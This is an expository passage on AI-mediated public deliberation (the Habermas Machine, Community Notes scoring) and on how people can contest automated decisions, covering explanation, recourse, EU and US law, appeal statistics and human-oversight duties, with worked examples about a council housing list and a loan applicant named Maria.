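|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst-housed come first | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| The worst-housed come first, but long waits add priority | 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| The council should allocate flats fairly | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

A program that maximised the average rating would pick the compromise. One that maximised the lowest rating, to protect whoever objects most, would pick the empty statement about fairness. In head-to-head votes, the majority's draft beats each of the others by three to two. The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which elects any draft that wins all its head-to-head votes, so it would pick the majority's draft.

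An earlier version of the system used ratings instead. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that ratings let people gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike something. Rankings remove that temptation, but they don't show that the two members hate the first draft while the other three would barely mind the second. Under this rule, a minority has to rely on the range of drafts and on the criticism stage.

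### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They chose one member of each group at random to mediate, trained that person, and paid a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the criticism stage. The machine's statements were longer (about 126 words, compared with 105), but members still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length.

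The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average after mediation. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. Agreement didn't rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, it did rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

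To measure how much weight minority opinions received, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into numbers and placed it on a line between "disagree" and "agree". Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a proportional weight of 0.29 in the first statements. This rose to 0.36 after the criticism stage. For example, if the majority's opinions averaged 1 on the line and the minority's averaged 0, the statement would have moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

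The members, however, moved more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority could therefore improve the text and still lose supporters. The weight also measures only where a statement falls between two positions, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. Outside raters saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view.

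No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. DeepMind replicated it with a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people representative of the UK population discussed nine questions. Agreement rose as before, and opinion in separate groups often shifted in the same direction. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Either good arguments or a slant in the machine's drafts could produce such a shift. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements swayed groups, but they analysed about 125 discussions and could have missed a modest effect. The assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that believed something false could have agreed on a statement that repeated it.

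The council needs to hear from 2,000 residents. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising approval in a very large group might produce short, bland statements like the one about fairness. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining the tables into clusters, and then combining the clusters. People could check the result at each level, but minority views could also lose weight each time. If each of three stages gave a minority only 80% of its proper weight, the minority would end up with about half.

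### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for points that people on opposite sides both accept. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. Until February 2022, X showed a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Raters tend to favour notes by their own side, so under this rule a large enough majority could publish any note that suited it.

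The new rule, set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the rater's general leniency, and i_n is the note's own helpfulness. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The program uses only the pattern of ratings to give every rater and every note a position on a line, f_u and f_n. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating if they are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

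X shows a note if its score, i_n, is at least 0.40. This score is the appeal the note would have for a rater with a viewpoint score of zero, who favours neither side. It excludes the rater's leniency, the support a note gets for being on the rater's side, and a baseline that is the same for every note.

Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters are at −1 on the line and 10 are at +1, μ is 0.2, and every rater's leniency is zero.

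| | Helpful to the 90 | Helpful to the 10 | Helpful overall | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 10% | 91% | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1.0 for the larger camp and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.1 for the smaller one. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.35, just below the threshold. Both camps rate note B at 0.7, so its f_n is zero and its i_n is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.50. The new rule therefore shows B and hides A, whereas the old rule would have shown A and hidden B.

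The real program also penalises large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) describes a penalty five times as heavy for i_n as for the viewpoint terms, so the program attributes support to viewpoint where it can. The result also depends on where zero falls. If the larger camp were at −0.2 instead of −1, the same ratings would give note A an i_n of 0.65, enough to pass. But its f_n would be −0.75, and X would block it under a separate rule that requires f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

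This method protects a small camp from being outvoted, but it also gives each camp something close to a veto. If the council used it on the flats, "long waits should add some priority" might pass, but neither side's main principle would. On X, the method works best on the least disputed topics. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 27.2% of notes about scams but 6.7% of notes about immigration.

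A single political line also can't represent people who disagree about something other than politics. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, they found a separate division, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the hidden notes may have been worse, and a model with two lines would still give them low helpfulness scores. But it would record that a group of raters found them useful, which the current model doesn't.

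### Useful notes that nobody sees

X does not show most Community Notes to the public. A study of 1.76 million notes by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% were never published (Fortune, 2025). Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85% in June 2026, counting only notes with at least five ratings. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that, over seven months, X had shown 18.0% of notes written by AI accounts and 8.9% of those written by people. Most of the notes it had not shown never received enough ratings for a verdict.

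These figures don't show how many useful notes X hides, because some hidden notes deserve to be hidden. Social Media Today reports that a Bloomberg analysis of 1.1 million notes found many unpublished ones to be accurate and helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used a simulation in which the researchers knew which notes were helpful. When raters differed widely in leniency, the program failed to publish more than 80% of the helpful notes. That was close to a worst case, so the result shows a risk in the method but doesn't estimate how many helpful notes X fails to publish.

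Notes also arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, on a platform where half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the rate of reposting halved every six hours, about 95% of reposts would happen before the note appeared.

The incentives for raters may reduce dissent further. In September 2022, X began tying the right to write notes to how often a person's ratings matched the final verdict. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared behaviour before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and among 1,202 people active in both periods, viewpoint became a weaker predictor of ratings. These people may have become fairer, or they may have learned to guess the verdict and conform to it. Alimohammadi and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because controversial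 posts attracted relatively fewer notes afterwards.

Bertani and colleagues found a similar decline in division after the switch from majority voting some months earlier, and interpreted it more favourably. Both studies compare different periods on a changing platform, so neither can establish what caused the decline. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by how consistent their ratings are after the model accounts for viewpoint, so that people who regularly disagree with the majority could keep their influence.

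### The case for AI facilitation

In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that existing methods leave too many people out. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. Written consultations attract more people but rarely get them to respond to one another, and public meetings favour people who speak confidently and have their evenings free. AI can translate, summarise and prompt people to reflect at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues would allow this only if it leaves people free to choose for themselves, encourages respect, gives everyone an equal chance to be heard, and supports citizens' work without doing it for them. They would keep AI out of formal decisions.

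In one experiment, AI-suggested rewording improved conversations between political opponents without changing anyone's policy views. In another, by Enríquez, a chatbot asked people for the reasons behind their opinions and added no information of its own. People's positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as those in the other groups. However, less extreme positions are a doubtful measure of better reasoning. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" may have understood the other side, or may have lost confidence in a good argument.

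Field trials are still small. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes a tool that followed a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and spoke for groups not in the room. Participants said it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but some of its contributions were too general, and they worried about relying on a program to imagine other people's views.

### What summaries leave out

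The council would probably start with a plain summary of the replies. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise opinions, using responses from thousands of Americans. For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most. A scoring model, trained on human judgements, then estimated how well each summary represented each person on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who felt they were in a minority, by up to 0.08 on trade tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The larger gap is about the same as the difference in overall score between the best and worst models.

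The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, and these scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. Fewer than one in ten people belonged to both minorities, so a council that asked residents whether they felt unheard would miss most of the unusual arguments. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

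People may also come to prefer the machine's words to their own. In Tessler and colleagues' study, participants reported at the end of 60.3% of discussions that their view hadn't changed, and in 66.6% that the group's final statement expressed it better than what they had written themselves. So in at least 26.9% of cases, people kept their view but preferred the machine's version of it. The clearer text may have helped them, but it may also have left out whatever was particular to them, such as a resident's account of nine years in a damp flat.

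Designers could go further and let AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) explores this approach because people have limited time to read and reply. The evidence so far is discouraging. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of language models began with about a third of the diversity of opinion found in human groups, so they had much less disagreement to work through.

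### Who chooses the objective

Somebody has to choose what these systems maximise. DeepMind chose approval, and X chose the 0.40 threshold and the single line. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders could test its rule. A council that bought a closed product couldn't tell whether a bland summary reflected its residents' views or the product's settings.

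Some political theorists object to the goal of agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine gives people a secondary role in their own deliberation because they never speak to one another and the program writes the text. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises Volpe's further objection that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they have stopped trying to resolve.

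That reply is reasonable for some statements, but the system's objective doesn't require it. If a vague text wins more votes than an honest account of the dispute, the system will choose the vague one. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that writes the agreed statement, and warn that the second kind may replace deliberation. The Habermas Machine writes the statement, although they also cite it as an example of AI identifying agreement.

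### Consensus or a record of dissent

The council could ask for several kinds of result. Pol.is, an online consultation platform, has people vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike. Researchers have also designed methods that choose a set of statements to represent opinions in proportion to how many people hold them.

| Result | What the council would receive about the flats | Who might disappear |
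|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | One text that most residents accept | The 40%, if the text adopts the majority's rule or avoids the question |
| Map of opinion | Groups of residents, with the statements each supports | Anyone whose view nobody has put into a statement |
| Proportional set of five | Three statements for need and two for waiting time | Groups much smaller than one in five |
| Consensus with the conflict named | A shared text, plus a line saying that residents disagree about need and waiting time | People with unusual reasons on either side |

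Zaghouani proposes the last of these. Every draft would have to name the unresolved conflict and include at least one minority criticism. The program would link each clause to the contributions behind it, and participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, normally up to three times a round. Among the drafts that met these conditions, it would pick the one with the highest score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

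Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main groups of opinion, diversity measures how well it reflects minority opinions, and erasure measures how much important criticism it omits. Combining these measures with endorsement in a weighted score allows the kind of trade-off that Sarma objected to. With equal weights, a draft could gain 0.2 in endorsement, lose 0.2 in diversity and keep the same total score. The fixed conditions limit such trade-offs, since the line about the conflict must stay however much endorsement its removal would gain. Zaghouani has not yet tested the design with people.

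A consensus statement is better than a record of dissent when a group needs words that everyone can sign, such as a joint letter to the housing minister. It is a poor basis for a decision that somebody may want to reopen, because it doesn't show who objected or why. However, a record of dissent can make a small disagreement look deep, and it can expose people if only three residents hold a view and everyone knows who they are.

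The allocation rule has to rank families, so the council can't write one that leaves the question open. It could still adopt the majority's rule by a vote and publish the case for waiting time beside it, stating how many residents supported that case and using words they had approved. If families were still on the list ten years later, the next council could read the objection.

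## How people can contest a decision made about them

A published objection may persuade a later council, but a family that loses its place on the housing list this year needs someone to review its own case. So does anyone refused a loan, a benefit or medical care with the help of a program. These people often know facts that are missing from the program's data and unknown to the staff, for instance that a suspicious cash deposit came from the sale of a car. To get the decision reversed, they have to find out what went wrong, reach someone with the power to correct it, and persuade that person.

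### Explanation, recourse and contestation

Suppose Maria asks a bank in the European Union for a loan of €10,000. The bank's program estimates a 62% chance that she will repay, and the bank lends only above 70%. She owes €9,000, but the bank's records show €18,000 because a credit agency has listed her car loan twice.

| | Maria's question | What the bank might answer | What happens to the refusal |
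|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did you refuse me? | Your debts are high for your income | It stands |
| Recourse | What could I change to be accepted? | Earn €4,000 more a year and apply again | It stands, but a later application may succeed |
| Contestation | How can I show that you were wrong? | We recorded debts of €18,000, so tell us if that is incorrect | The bank reviews it and can reverse it |

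*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which tries to change a future decision, from contestation, which tries to change a past one. Recourse assumes that the bank judged correctly. If Maria followed the advice in the table, she might take a second job to make up for a debt she doesn't have.

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information on which they can base a demand to revoke a decision. Maria would still need a reviewer who could act on her demand, but without the information she could only tell the reviewer that the refusal felt wrong.

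### What it means for the bank to be wrong

The best proof that the bank was wrong would be that Maria would have repaid, but nobody can observe that on the day she applies. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) therefore defines two kinds of error, both judged by the bank's own standards. The paper uses those standards because most disputes are negotiated out of court, and a bank will find it hard to reject an argument based on rules it chose.

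Let y be 1 if Maria would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let x stand for the true facts about her that the bank takes into account, p(x) for the true share of people with those facts who repay, and τ for the bank's threshold, here 0.7. The decision that the facts support is

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank doesn't know p, and it may not know x either. It has an estimate, p̂, and a set of recorded facts, x̃, so its actual decision is

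d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank's decision to refuse someone, d̂(x̃), is normatively contestable if it differs from y, meaning the person would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x), meaning the person's true facts met the bank's threshold.

If 60% of people with Maria's true facts repay, the refusal was correct on the evidence, even if she would have repaid. If 80% repay, it was wrong on the evidence, even if she would later have lost her job and defaulted. When the bank sets a threshold, it accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid, but that does not excuse refusing someone whose true facts put her above the threshold.

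### Why a strange explanation isn't enough

Many researchers hope explanations will reveal errors by conflicting with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a program on 800 German credit records and found that it refused a loan of 1,344 to an applicant it would have accepted for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't make anybody a safer borrower, so the applicant would have good reason to think something was wrong.

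However, the explanation doesn't show whether the program was wrong to refuse the smaller loan or wrong to accept the larger one. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an invented bank that should accept everyone whose chance of repaying is at least 0.5, but whose faulty program accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 would discover that someone at 0.26 gets a loan, which looks arbitrary, but the bank should have refused them both.

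They prove similar results for two other popular methods. One estimates how strongly each fact pushes the answer up or down in cases like the applicant's, and the other finds a short rule that nearly always gives the same answer as the program in similar cases. Even if the applicant's common sense is correct, a conflict with either method's explanation shows at most that the program makes a mistake somewhere near her case, as almost every program does.

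Freiesleben and colleagues had allowed the program in the credit example to fit its training data too closely. It judged about 68% of test applicants correctly, while accepting everybody would have been correct for about 70%. A real lender's program would probably give fewer absurd explanations, but an applicant who received one would face the same difficulty.

### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

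Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that give stronger grounds for contesting a decision. The most straightforward is evidence that a record is wrong. If Maria proves that she owes €9,000 and the program accepts her at that figure, the refusal is epistemically contestable. This argument depends on the program being right about people in general, which the bank can hardly dispute while it relies on the program. To make the argument, Maria needs to see the data the bank holds on her and be able to rerun the program with corrected values.

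People can also contest a decision with evidence that the program never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and prove that if a lender makes the best possible predictions, using extra facts will not increase its wrong decisions on average.

The proof counts wrong decisions, and it holds only if the lender's threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, because a default costs it nine times as much as turning away a good customer. It has 100 applicants, of whom 94 would repay. If it knows nothing more, it accepts them all and makes six mistakes. Then it learns that 50 of them are certain to repay and that each of the others has an 88% chance. It refuses the others, 44 of whom would have repaid, so it makes 44 mistakes. Its losses still fall, from 54 units (six defaults at nine units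 each) to 44. More evidence can therefore reduce the lender's losses while leaving more good borrowers without a loan. Applicants will also volunteer only the facts that help them, so the lender would have to check what they send.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good programs, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Arbitrary choices in training, such as random starting values, can produce programs with the same overall accuracy that disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 such programs, and 70 would refuse Maria while 30 would accept her. If her facts support a loan, 70 programs are wrong about her. If they don't, 30 are wrong. So a program picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her, and in general

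chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that accept and the share that refuse

The smaller share can't exceed 50%, so this bound can never establish that a refusal was probably wrong. It also describes the chance involved in the bank's choice of program. If Maria's facts don't support a loan, she got one of the 70 programs that correctly refused her. Disagreement among the programs is therefore a better reason to have a person review a refusal than to reverse it automatically. Comparing programs would not help Maria with her duplicated car loan, because all 100 would read the same wrong record.

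### Errors that a counterfactual may not reveal

A bank may prefer to answer Maria with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result, because it is easy to produce and understand. Huang and Grote argue that this is an unreliable way to find errors in a record. If the bank tells Maria that she would have got the loan with debts below €12,000, she will see at once that its figure for her debts is wrong, but she won't if it tells her only that she needed €4,000 more income. Both statements can be true of the same decision, and nothing ensures that she receives the useful one. The bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

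It is even harder to discover that a program predicts the wrong thing. Huang and Grote give the example of health costs, which are a poor measure of health needs. A program that predicts costs may give low priority to sick people who have had little treatment, and a counterfactual explanation will accurately describe how it reached that result without revealing the mistake. For Huang and Grote, the question is whether anyone should use the program at all, and they make its developers and users responsible for the answer. That is sensible, because no patient could find the fault from her own file, but it gives her no individual claim.

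Patients could contest such a program together. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using a French welfare agency's fraud-detection program as a test case. They distinguish individual from collective contestation, and action in the courts from action through other channels. A group of claimants, or a charity acting for them, can compare many files and notice that the program keeps flagging people with irregular hours.

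Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting discrimination. If a woman learns that a bank would have lent to her had she been a man with the same finances, she has grounds to contest the decision without showing that she would have repaid. This is consistent with Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately consider only errors about the facts, not discrimination.

Huang and Grote also use a lower standard of proof. They ask what information is enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should reverse the decision. By Huang and Grote's standard, the applicant who could have borrowed 1,382 but not 1,344 might well deserve a review.

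One counterfactual is rarely enough even to check for discrimination. A program might accept an applicant if she were both white and a man, but not if she were only one of these. With three protected characteristics, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. If the bank chooses which ones to disclose, it can pick those least likely to embarrass it.

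Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the program, with help from a caseworker because people often don't know which facts are relevant. Without a limit, somebody could combine many answers to copy the program or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder who was rejected after personality tests that were described in a lawsuit as irrelevant to the service jobs he wanted. A better score might have got him an interview, but to contest the rejection he would have needed to connect his score with his illness and show that the illness didn't affect his work.

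### From notice to correction

Information is only useful if there is a procedure for acting on it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, call an AI system contestable if it stays open to human intervention throughout its life, and they want its operators to learn from disputes. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises a model by Lyons and colleagues that follows a single dispute from notice of the decision to review. Together, these accounts suggest six steps, which the table applies to the benefit office.

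| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The office tells the claimant about the decision, the program's part in it and her right to contest it | The letter stops her payment and doesn't mention a program |
| Grounds | She sees the reasons and the data | The letter says only that she "did not meet the criteria" |
| Submission | She sends her objection and any new evidence | The deadline passes while she waits for bank statements |
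| Human review | Somebody with the power to reverse the decision judges it afresh | The reviewer starts from the program's mark, or can only send the case back |
| Remedy | The office restores the payment and makes good the loss | The money arrives after she has lost her flat |
| Correction | The office fixes the fault for everybody | It pays her and goes on flagging other shift workers |

A failure at any step can make the others useless. The office could hide the program's mark until the reviewer has recorded her judgement, as in the tie-breaker scheme, so that she doesn't just follow the program again. She would also need to see the claimant's new evidence.

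The procedure also depends on who has the burden of proof. Huang and Grote observe that contestation leaves the claimant to detect the error, while *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair and followed the rules. The difference is largest when evidence is scarce. If nobody can establish where the cash deposit came from, the claimant loses under the first approach and wins under the second. An office that took on the burden of proof for every claim would pay more fraudulent ones, so it might do so only for decisions that stop a payment people already live on.

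*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) recommends published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Timelines matter most for the remedy, since a reversal six months late can't undo an eviction. To correct rules, Alfrink and colleagues recommend monitoring disputes for signs of a fault in the system. But people with time, confidence and good language skills are more likely to complain, so an office that corrected its program only in response to complaints would gradually make the program fairer to them, and might never hear from the people the program treats worst.

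Alfrink and colleagues tried out a diagram of their approach in five workshops with 18 practitioners, who used it to produce ten designs for more contestable public systems. The workshops are useful evidence about how designers understand the idea, but they don't show whether claimants would get better decisions, because the designs were only concepts.

### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank, for example, may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The bank normally has a month to tell her what it has done about her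 request, and can extend this by two more months. But the regulation doesn't specify who reviews the decision or what happens if the customer wins.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 more useful. The first, on 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores for lenders. An agency could say it only calculated the score, and a lender could say it only received the score, so neither would have to answer for an automated decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

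In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an Austrian customer was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court handling the dispute, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

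The court added that it could be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual has the weaknesses that Huang and Grote describe. Two simpler GDPR rights are more useful to Maria, the right to obtain a copy of her data and the right to have errors in it corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the regulation can also support a right to test the program with other values and to learn how far equally good programs disagree. That is their interpretation, and neither ruling recognises such a right.

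Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. A person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies when a human makes the decision with the machine's help, but it gives no right to a review. If a loan officer glances at a score and refuses a customer, the customer may therefore be entitled to an explanation but may still depend on the SCHUFA ruling to contest the refusal.

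Article 86 is in force, but a lender could argue that no system is yet legally high-risk, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the amended text, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the delayed provisions. However, most of the rules that define high-risk systems and set duties for them now apply only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Those uses also include recruitment, education, and life and health insurance, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

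Older systems create a further gap. Under the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore argue that an unchanged scoring program stays outside Article 86 indefinitely. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

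In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days. This would lead Maria straight to the duplicated loan. But neither law obliges the lender to reconsider its refusal once the agency has corrected the report, so she may have to apply again.

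### How many people appeal, and how many win

There is no general count of appeals against decisions that a program made or influenced. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance and YouTube. KFF, a health policy research organisation, compiled the insurance figures from data that insurers report to the government. The insurance figures cover refusals whether or not an AI system was involved. YouTube's figures come from its own copyright transparency report and cover Content ID, a program that automatically finds copyrighted material in videos.

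| Decisions | Share that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals to approve treatment in advance, Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7%, fully or in part |
| Refused claims, HealthCare.gov plans, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
| Content ID copyright claims on YouTube, first half of 2021 | About 0.5% | 60% |

The US government pays private Medicare Advantage plans to insure older and disabled people. In November 2023, the estates of two members sued UnitedHealth, the largest provider, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off nursing care against doctors' advice. They also allege that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth says the program only helps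 plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith.

The reversals do not establish the 90% error rate that the plaintiffs describe. If 0.2% of patients appealed and 90% of them won, the appeals show that about two refusals in every thousand were wrong, but not how many of the other 998 were.

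### What few appeals and many reversals mean

Still, the Medicare Advantage figures are worrying. For every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 117 and won about 96. The appeal figures don't show how many of the other 883 refusals were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the contested ones, there would be another 721 errors. The number could also be zero, if everyone with a good case appealed, or anything in between.

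People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and their doctors may encourage them, so 721 is probably far too high. But someone with a strong case may be too ill to appeal, may not know they can, or may not think it worth the trouble. A person with a 40% chance of recovering €30 can expect to gain €12, which is hardly worth an afternoon of paperwork. Decisions about small sums will therefore attract few appeals, even if they are often wrong.

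A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake. A doctor may send a scan that was missing from the first request, in which case the insurer's refusal was right on the evidence it had, even though it was wrong about the patient. An organisation may also give way because a dispute costs more than the claim. On YouTube, a copyright owner who doesn't respond to a dispute within 30 days loses the claim, so some of the 60% may be cases where the owner didn't bother to respond.

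Finding the hidden errors requires examining refusals whether or not anyone appealed them. The inspector general of the American health department reviewed a random sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2023, 130 of every 1,000 refusals would have been wrong. If each of the 96 successful appeals corrected one of them, 34 would have remained uncorrected. That is far fewer than 721, but with about 3.2 million refusals that year, it would still be more than 100,000 requests. The estimate is rough because the years differ and some reversals will have rested on new documents.

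A benefit office could do the same on a small scale. Suppose it drew 200 uncontested refusals at random and found that eight were wrong. It would estimate that about 4% of its uncontested refusals were wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 2% to 8%, and eight people would get their money without having to appeal. The reviewer would have to ask the claimants for evidence as well as read their files.

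## Whether staff can overrule the machine

Officials review appeals only after the letter has gone out and the payment has stopped. A caseworker who notices that a program has wrongly marked a case as suspicious can prevent both, but only if she has the power to overrule the program and won't suffer for using it. EU law will soon require that power for many systems. Staff in Polish job centres had it for several years but hardly ever used it.

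### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many that assess people for jobs, loans or public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system's overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job.

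Like the other postponed rules for high-risk systems, the duty does not apply until 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in policing and critical infrastructure. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it does not apply to AI inside products such as medical devices until 2 August 2028.

Requiring staff to be aware of automation bias doesn't ask for much. The doctors with 20 hours of AI training, described earlier, still reasoned less accurately after wrong suggestions. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't specify how to measure that. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments, which cost more and have to fit each setting. A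 checklist can confirm that the benefit program has an override button and that staff attended a course, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they press the button on the right files.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

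### Does the duty protect anyone?

Ben Green thinks such duties can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people can't do the checking the policies require. The policies then make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can say a human makes the final decision. They also move blame onto staff. If the benefit program keeps flagging shift workers, its vendor can say it only gave advice and the council can say a caseworker made every decision, which leaves the caseworker to answer for a tool she didn't choose.

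Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

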